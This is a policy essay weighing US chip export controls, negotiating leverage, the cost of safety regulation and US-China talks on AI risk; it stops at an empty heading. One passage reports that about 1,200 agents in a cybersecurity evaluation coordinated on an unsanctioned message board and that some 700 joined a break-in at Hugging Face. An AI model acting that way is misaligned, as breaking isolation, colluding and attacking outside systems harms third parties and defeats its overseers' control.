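Amodei had hoped that a comfortable lead would weaken the claim that any American caution lets China win. In 2026 the United States had far more compute than China and better models, but officials kept making the claim. In September President Trump boasted that the country was leading China and everyone else, declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues found little concern in the administration about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's tone had softened by November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The administration did give up part of its lead when it approved the H200 sales, but it did so for a quarter of the proceeds, not to gain time.

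The companies' record is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably spend some of the months between finishing a model and releasing it on testing. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a late release does not necessarily mean slower development. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a buffer, but he wrote in January that AI was already producing much of the company's code and substantially speeding up its work on new systems. He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within a year or two.

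A lead is supposed to give the leader time to respond to warnings, and one came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It also shows one benefit of a lead, since American developers had a chance to study the failure before Chinese models became equally capable.

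Outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead OpenAI used for safety work, because they can see when a company releases a model but not how much compute it devotes to alignment or whether it has delayed a training run. Amodei's plan needs rules that make the leading companies slow down together, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. He complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both halves of the plan, the chip controls and the regulation. The November rule on chip rental has since strengthened the chip controls, but it does not require American developers to use any of their lead for safety.

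## Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement with China?

Even if nobody uses the American lead in AI to proceed more cautiously, it could still be useful as something to trade in negotiations. Chip controls can make China more willing to accept a joint limit on AI, but only if China expects Washington to lift them in return and then honor the agreement. The record since 2025 gives Beijing little reason to expect either. The controls matter less for narrower agreements, such as one to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, because both governments already want that result.

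### Leverage against trust

Many effective altruists thought the H200 decision was a serious mistake, but Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler defended it in *alesziegler's quick takes*. Alesziegler argued that if superintelligence may be near, the right response is an international pause, which requires trust between the United States and China. Hostile steps erode that trust, especially when they concern AI.

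A specialist who works on export-control policy replied that a pause requires leverage first, because China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. If Washington evened up access to compute beforehand, the specialist argued, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to sign. Countries give up weapons as part of an arms treaty, not before it. The specialist added that the controls had already damaged relations with China, so easing them now would give away the advantage without restoring trust.

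In reply, alesziegler said this would make sense if Washington were trying to force China into a joint pause. But the Biden administration had no such plan when it wrote the controls, and the Trump administration is even further from having one. A deal needs both leverage and trust. The United States has plenty of leverage from its general power but lacks trust, and it can regain some by reversing a hostile step. Similarly, share prices fell when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025 and partly recovered when he withdrew some, although investors knew he might change his mind again.

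The specialist's claim that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage has not held up well. The H800, the H20 and the rental of chips abroad all showed that the controls have gaps. Washington has to close such gaps to keep its leverage, and each time it does, it angers Beijing again.

alesziegler would prefer that the United States first offer China a shared regulatory framework and say openly that controls will follow if China refuses, much as Western governments linked their sanctions on Russia to its invasion of Ukraine. The United States should try to win outright only after a refusal. If it applies the pressure first and the pressure fails, China races anyway and becomes more hostile and less trusting of Washington.

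Erich Grunewald, another critic in the thread, pointed out that a president could perhaps try one plan and then the other, but individual advocates can't choose the order and have to allow for a government that never seeks an agreement. In that case, he thinks the controls help a lot because they give American developers some slack that one can hope they will use for safety. He also doubts that easing the controls unilaterally would make a pause much more likely. He differs most on this point from alesziegler, who fears that the controls could damage later negotiations.

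### When each of them is right

An example with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose China rates outcomes from 0 to 10. A limit that both countries keep is worth 8 to China if it can buy chips again, and 5 if the controls stay. A limit that China keeps and the United States breaks is worth 0. Racing is worth 6 without controls and 4 under controls that work.

If China thinks the United States will keep a deal with probability *q*, then signing is worth *q* times the value of a kept deal. China signs when *q* is greater than the value of racing divided by the value of a kept deal.

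| Situation | Value of racing | Value of a kept deal | Confidence China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Controls that China expects a deal to end | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| The same, but the controls leak | 5.5 | 8 | 69% |
| Controls that China expects to outlast a deal | 4 | 5 | 80% |

If Beijing is 60% confident that Washington will keep its word, it signs when effective controls are in force and it expects a deal to end them. Without controls it refuses, as the specialist predicts. But if Beijing expects the controls to be permanent, they are worse for an agreement than no controls, because they reduce the value of a deal to Beijing even more than they reduce the value of racing.

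The controls may also lower China's confidence in the United States. Suppose China would be 80% confident without the controls but is only 45% confident with them. If that difference is why China refuses to sign, alesziegler is right.

The order that alesziegler recommends works best in this example. Before any controls exist, China is still 80% confident, but it knows that refusing means racing under controls, so it needs to be only 50% confident to agree. The threat has to be credible, though, and China could stockpile chips while it negotiated. The controls are already four years old, so it is too late to follow this order in full, but Washington could still state the conditions for lifting them.

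The table covers only China's decision, but alesziegler raised a problem on the American side in a later post. Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept a lower limit than the American one, because China's official history attributes a century of humiliation to technological backwardness. Any limit would therefore have to be the same for both countries, and the further ahead the United States is, the more it would give up by accepting one. Successful chip controls could make China more willing to sign an agreement but the United States less willing.

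This may be why the nuclear treaties of the Cold War came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up, alesziegler suggested. That fits the first agreement to limit missile numbers, which came in 1972, but not the partial ban on nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union signed in 1963, when the American arsenal was much larger.

The American lead may also be too small to make racing look hopeless to China. *Contain and verify*, a LessWrong essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, warns that China might yield only if the US had a dominant lead, which is far from assured. A lead of six to nine months is not dominant, though the American lead in compute comes closer.

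The political scientist William Norris gives three conditions for economic pressure to work. The country applying it must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant, since economic pain won't make a state give up an interest it considers existential. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade applies these conditions to China and thinks American tariffs and export controls met none of them. For AI chips, the first two look closer to being met, because Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere and Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. A demand that China accept lasting inferiority would surely fail the third condition, though an equal limit on both countries might meet it.

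### What Beijing seems to believe

China's leaders do not publish how they see the AI race, and the signs conflict. Chip controls were absent from the talks between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes partly to China's reduced urgency as it builds up its own industry. China's rationing of the H200 also suggests reduced urgency. Washington cannot gain much in negotiations by offering chips that Beijing will not let in.

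Rented chips matter more to China. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, IFP had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except maybe Taiwan. Access to chipmaking tools would probably be worth even more to China because it would strengthen the industry Beijing is protecting, which is also why Washington would be least willing to offer it.

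Beijing has little reason to believe that a safety agreement would end the controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He says Washington refused to trade chips for safety that year and should refuse again. The bills now before Congress would make it even harder for a president to promise an end to the controls. A president can withdraw an executive rule in return for a treaty, but would need Congress to lift a statutory ban on Blackwell sales.

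Recent US-China bargains over technology have not held for long. In June 2025, Washington eased some controls to get rare earths and at least implicitly promised to issue no new ones. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that Washington extended its controls in late September to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists, and that China brought in a comprehensive control regime for rare earths two weeks later. Another truce that autumn again included a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. The November 2026 rule strained that understanding, although American officials had been complaining for some time that magnets were arriving too slowly. Because part of the bargain was never written down, each government can say that the other cheated first, and it is hard to prove either wrong.

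The rule came out on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and called the rule economic coercion, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The state-run paper also quoted Chen Hong of East China Normal University, who attributed the timing to domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" but asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

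The meeting still went ahead and was unusually warm. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, a rare honour, and China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said Beijing's restraint was practical. In their view, Beijing saw that a divided administration had produced the rule, so it wanted to stay on good terms with the president. It also hoped to prevent further controls before the trade truce came up for renewal on 10 January. The meeting is good evidence that a new control need not stop the two governments from talking, but much weaker evidence about whether China would rely on an American promise for its security.

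Some Americans believe that China regards AI safety as a trick. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's National Security Council, says that Beijing sees arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Chinese scholars who wrote about the May summit were less blunt. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and cloud services. She also said that China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) includes her views and those of colleagues who want to cooperate on cyberattacks and loss of control.

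Cai objects to rules written in Washington but takes the dangers seriously, as do Chinese researchers. The researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. But a new chip control justified by security is what Cai warned about, and it must make her kind of argument for cooperation harder to win in Beijing.

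### Mallaby's case for a trade

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. But in April 2026 he argued in the New York Times that they had failed and that Washington should seek an AI safety agreement with Beijing. He explained his reasoning at greater length in an interview with The Wire China.

Mallaby says the controls have left China about six months behind, which he thinks is worth little. He argues that they also antagonise the one country whose help the United States needs to keep powerful downloadable models away from criminals and terrorists. He wants both governments to review models before release, roughly as regulators review medicines, and to stop dangerous ones from being released in downloadable form. He argues that other countries would have to go along because none has its own supply of both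 chips and models. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them to get the agreement, but he would not drop them unilaterally.

Mallaby changed his mind partly because of an eight-day book tour of China. Friends from the Biden administration had told him that Chinese officials and companies did not care about AI safety, yet in about 30 conversations people kept raising the subject before he did. The head of one Chinese AI company told him that the company might not be able to keep releasing its models openly for much longer. The people he met were mostly academics and company people who had come to discuss a book about AI, and he does not claim that they speak for the government. The book's Chinese translator cautioned him that elites were discussing safety but that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate.

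McGuire, now Mallaby's colleague, debated him on the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. McGuire said the Biden team had considered managing AI jointly with China but judged this far riskier than a large American lead, because the team did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. He also denied that the US would have to offer China chips to get an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, because neither wanted a stolen warhead to go off. If China has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, it does not need to be offered chips in return for helping.

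Other experts are similarly divided. McGuire wants tighter controls alongside talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubts that the talks would be the same if China were far ahead. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks a strategy that publicly links Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue harder. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping both export controls and open-source policy out of the safety talks.

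McGuire's argument is more persuasive where interests really coincide. China gives up almost nothing by sharing warnings about a terrorist plot, and the talks in Geneva show how a demand for chips can displace discussion of safety. But Mallaby is asking for more than shared warnings. Open release has won Chinese models many users abroad, and Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home while letting foreigners download it, a possibility Mallaby raises himself. Forbidding such downloads would be a real sacrifice, and a joint pause would be a much larger one. China could reasonably want something in return for either.

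### Trade, Taiwan and the risk of war

A reader of Mowshowitz's post against the H200 sales defended the sales as a way to avoid nuclear war. The reader argued that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that China has more reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone if it profits from them. The reader also recalled that Japan had found the American embargo so threatening that it attacked Pearl Harbor. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* made the same comparison in October 2022, when the controls began, although it treated them as necessary.

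Japan's position in 1941 was far more desperate than China's is now. Most of the fuel for its war in China came from the United States, and its reserves began to run down when Washington cut off the oil. Japan could also replace that oil by seizing the fields of the Dutch East Indies, which would produce for whoever held them. Chip controls don't put China under a similar deadline, because the chips it already owns keep working and Huawei makes more every year. A chip shortage delays better models, but it doesn't ground an air force as an oil shortage can.

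The comparison is more useful as a warning about expectations. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace while leaders expect it to continue, and can push them towards war when they expect to lose it. His *When Trade Leads to War* (2022), written just after Beijing had escalated its threats over Taiwan, discusses the limits of economic ties as a force for peace. An article in War on the Rocks notes that a large volume of trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If Copeland is right, selling China chips that Washington might cut off would do little to reassure Beijing. Steady controls might even be less dangerous than sales that start and stop.

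China is unlikely to invade Taiwan to seize TSMC's plants, because it might be unable to keep them running. War on the Rocks lists what they depend on, including Dutch lithography machines with German light sources and optics, mostly American design software, and speciality chemicals from Japan. But China might instead attack or blockade Taiwan to deny the chips to the United States. American companies would then lose far more AI compute than Chinese ones, and both the chip controls and Beijing's own refusal to import Nvidia's chips widen that difference.

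Another argument for the controls is that they make war less likely. In Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that China can easily out-manufacture the United States, so it would lose a war mainly if American technology decided the fight quickly. He argues that Chinese leaders cannot rule that out while the United States leads in AI, and that a delay of five or ten years might be enough for China to get a less warlike leader. Smith admits it is unclear how language models would be used in battle.

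In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, noting that the United States used atomic bombs when no other country had them. If Beijing expects the American lead to keep growing, it could also have a reason to attack sooner, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

Outsiders don't know how Chinese leaders weigh these things, but the military balance around Taiwan and the island's own politics probably matter more to them than chips do. Four years of controls have passed without a war. This is only weak evidence against the Pearl Harbor comparison, because Japan attacked when its oil was running out, and the chip controls have not yet hurt China that much.

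## Would stricter American safety rules hand the lead to China?

By the best public estimate, the safety rules that American states had drafted by the end of 2025 would shorten developers' lead over China by a few days. Some of the bills before Congress in December 2026 could shorten it by months, because they would let the government hold back a model or limit how fast AI improves. Opponents of regulation seldom distinguish between the state rules and these bills.

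In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, according to WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

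### Alexander's sum

Scott Alexander tried to quantify this argument in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the race into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications they build on those models. He writes that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China (Epoch AI's later count implies about seven). A model's quality depends mainly on compute, so the advantage carries over to models.

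Alexander expects China to do best at applying AI. It is already ahead in much of manufacturing, and its government can override worries about jobs or intellectual property. He thinks Beijing plans to spend about ten years catching up on chips, stay a year or two behind on models in the meantime, and put its weaker AI into factories, robots and drones while the US still uses its stronger AI mainly to answer questions.

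He then looks at what safety advocates were asking for. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball would broadly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may do, and would bar them from punishing employees who report violations. Developers would also have to test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if so. Alexander leaves out one stricter provision. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025).

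Alexander based his estimate of the cost of testing on two nonprofits that already do it, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% overall. He added another 1% for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and location checks on chips.

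If each unit of training costs 2% more, a tenfold American advantage falls to about 9.8 (10/1.02), and Epoch AI's sevenfold ratio falls to 6.9. Alexander reads IFP's figures as showing that selling China advanced chips would reduce the advantage to about twofold. He therefore finds it odd that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety rules for the sake of the race and also worked to loosen the chip controls.

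The result does not depend much on the 2% estimate. If the rules added 10%, the advantage would still be 9.1. Alexander accepts that ten such rules could tip a close race, and ten that each added 10% would reduce the advantage to 3.9. He also excludes laws on bias and fairness, such as Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and employers that make decisions with AI to assess its effects every year. Such laws affect applications, where China is strongest, and extra compute does not make up for them.

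Alexander even thinks safety rules might help the United States in the race. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their models' weights, and precautions against an AI escaping also help protect against Chinese spies. Safety advocates also want chips that reveal their location, which would make them harder to smuggle. American caution might strengthen Chinese officials who want their own country to be careful. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher ones.

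The events of 2026 support some of this. Congress took up chip tracking in the Chip Security Act. But better protection of weights would not stop distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Alexander's warning about an accident came true in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in prompted several bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the break-in, the kind of accident Alexander hoped modest rules would make less likely.

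### Krishnan's reply

The essayist Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points and disputes the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that compliance costs far more than the salaries of the people who do it. Facebook has about 2,000 legal staff out of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view they slow the company by much more than 2.5%, because everyone else has to work around them. If AI soon helps to improve AI, lost speed matters more than lost money. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would welcome more compliance work. (A reader who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want some care taken, and that many had chosen to work at Anthropic.)

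Krishnan is right that delay is a different kind of burden, but he doesn't show that it is large. Alexander's 1% already includes a guess about delay by people inside the companies. For the rules to do as much damage as chip sales, they would have to make training five times as expensive, an increase some 4,000 times the direct cost of testing. Legal review presumably doesn't slow Facebook down enough to have that effect.

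He also doubts that China is content to follow. DeepSeek's founder says he believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party has often moved capital quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. This is a good reason not to assume that Beijing's plan will last, but it weakens Alexander's calculation less, because a government can redirect money within months and still need years to build the plants that make advanced chips and memory.

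Krishnan's remaining objection is that regulation tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after September 11, 2001. He conceded that most proposals at the time would not yet do serious harm. Alexander had predicted that the next demands would be for audits and chip location, and both followed. But by December 2026 Congress also had a bill before it that could limit the growth of AI capabilities, which goes far beyond any measure whose cost Alexander had estimated.

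### What a delay costs

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If progress is steady, this roughly converts money into time. A 2% rise in training costs uses up log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9%, of the lead, which is three to six days. Conversely, if the whole lead is *L* months, a delay of *d* months reduces the tenfold compute advantage to a factor of 10^(1 − *d*/*L*).

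| What the United States gives up | Advantage left if tenfold is worth one year | Advantage left if tenfold is worth two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of training costs | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| One month | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Three months | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Chip sales, by Alexander's figures | 2 | 2 |

A delay would have to last 8 to 17 months to shrink the American lead as much as the chip sales. But the table probably overstates that lead, since released Chinese models are only about six to nine months behind. A three-month delay would use up a third to a half of that gap.

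The effect also depends on what the government delays. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build and a review takes three. If the review holds up only the release, every model comes out three months late, and the gap between released American and Chinese models shrinks by three months in total. During the review, the developer can use the finished model to build the next one. Chinese companies that learn from American models by distillation also have to wait for the release.

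A review that delays internal use would set American developers back further. If each model helps to build the next, every generation would take nine months instead of six. After three generations, American developers would be nine months behind where they would otherwise have been, which is as long as their entire current lead.

### The accord and the bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, places only a light burden on the companies. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. The accord creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't set a common testing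 method or have the government appoint the auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is unlikely to delay a model for long.

The three bills before Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

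| Measure | What it would do | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and outside audits | Spending |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by licensed private organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Spending, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before any advanced model's release | Delay before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use as well as release, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Delay in development |

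Alexander's calculation still holds for most of the FRONTIER Act. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised, covered any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached". The visibility came from published reports and audits, and the maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A full year of the maximum fine for one violation would total $365 million, about 1.5% of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

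The bill let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such an order could delay development by months, but only when the government believed a catastrophe was imminent.

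A shortage of qualified assessors could also cause delay. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares this danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The July bill required licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending. Those assessments were to be ongoing, so a queue would not automatically have stopped a release. The MONITOR Act is more vulnerable to delay because it combines private assessors with approval before release.

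The government may already have delayed American models without any of these laws. Representative Ted Lieu said in July that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public because of their hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Chinese models still trailed late in the year, so a short delay evidently does not give China the lead.

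The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the proposal hardest to reconcile with Alexander's reassurance. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. If such a limit halved the speed of American progress and Chinese developers continued at their current pace, a nine-month lead would disappear in eighteen months. The more Chinese progress depends on imitating American models, the longer the lead would last.

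That is a real drawback, but Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could give up some of it to develop AI more carefully. A rule that binds every American developer also avoids the problem with Johnson's advice, which is that a company loses by slowing down alone. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, gives this as his reason for rejecting voluntary rules. The SAFE AI Act would use the lead well only if CAISI imposed its limits when the systems were most dangerous and lifted them before the lead ran out. The act might also come too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

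### Who says that China will win?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors have traced how American companies came to use the race with China as an argument about policy. They follow the argument from 2017 onward through advertisements, congressional testimony and submissions to government, and note what each speaker wanted at the time. One of the four describes the findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

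Technology companies and investors have repeatedly argued that regulation would help China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind China. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* found that companies had earlier used the same argument against a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms.

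This shows that companies use the argument when it suits them, but it doesn't show that the argument is false or how often it works. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that Washington policymakers lose their enthusiasm for regulation when he brings up China, but he is judging his own persuasiveness. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but in 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, despite years of industry warnings about China.

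The story also came from outside the companies. The same article describes how researchers worried about catastrophic AI helped persuade the Biden administration that whoever built human-level AI first might dominate everyone else. Some of them worked at institutes that the effective altruist foundation Open Philanthropy had funded. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. In September 2026 the usual roles reversed, when company heads asked for a slower pace and politicians told them that China would win.

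Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the bolder claim that American interests have almost entirely constructed the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people at most mental work. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also not gathered the country's compute into one project, as a state-led race would require. This supports Alexander's view of China as a follower. It is weaker evidence of what China would do if it saw the United States nearing superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

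### China's own rules

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Sacks complained that the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China already had binding national rules for chatbots. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if their services are open to the public and could influence opinion. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. The United States had no comparable national law at the time.

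American witnesses have even cited China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses a Senate hearing at which the head of DeepMedia AI cautioned senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that China lets its developers do as they like.

The Chinese measures, however, are mainly about political control. They require generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid calls to overthrow the state. They also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, whereas the SAFE AI Act would be strictest about internal use. A developer could comply with all the Chinese measures and still build a system it cannot control.

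China's experience therefore provides little evidence of what a country would lose by limiting capabilities. Zhipu's rapid model releases do suggest that registration need not take long. Chinese advocates of stricter safety rules also face Johnson's objection in reverse. At a Shanghai conference in summer 2025, one participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

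## What have US-China talks on AI risk achieved?

The talks have produced a regular forum on AI risk, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and two statements that people should stay in charge of weapons. They have not limited what developers in either country may build. The channel could be the most useful result, but it will work only if each government quickly learns what its own companies' systems have done. The United States has no national law that would ensure this.

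### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

Biden's one concrete result came in November 2024, when he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so the statement required little of either. It still had some diplomatic value, because China had suspended arms-control talks with the United States four months earlier over US arms sales to Taiwan.

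Trump and Xi revived the AI talks in Beijing in May 2026, and their officials held a working session in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

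The White House announced the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same dialogue and channel in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but called the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

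Bessent described the aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against "illusions" about their differences. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour.

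| Meeting | What came out of it | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Every other military use of AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI risk | What the talks should produce |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, what each side must disclose |
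| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A spoken understanding on military AI | Its exact terms, and any means of checking them |

UDN reported that officials had planned the second session of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No report that it took place had surfaced by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the two sides met, who attended or what they agreed. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that they did not meet, because these governments do not announce everything they discuss.

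The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that the September session was held during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and that follow-up would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This has advantages, since He and Bessent are far more senior than the officials who led the Geneva delegations and have other reasons to keep meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs or magnets could now interrupt talks about runaway agents, and both men are used to trading concessions. Bessent's department is also directly involved in the chip dispute. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on chip rental, which the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

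### The understanding on military AI

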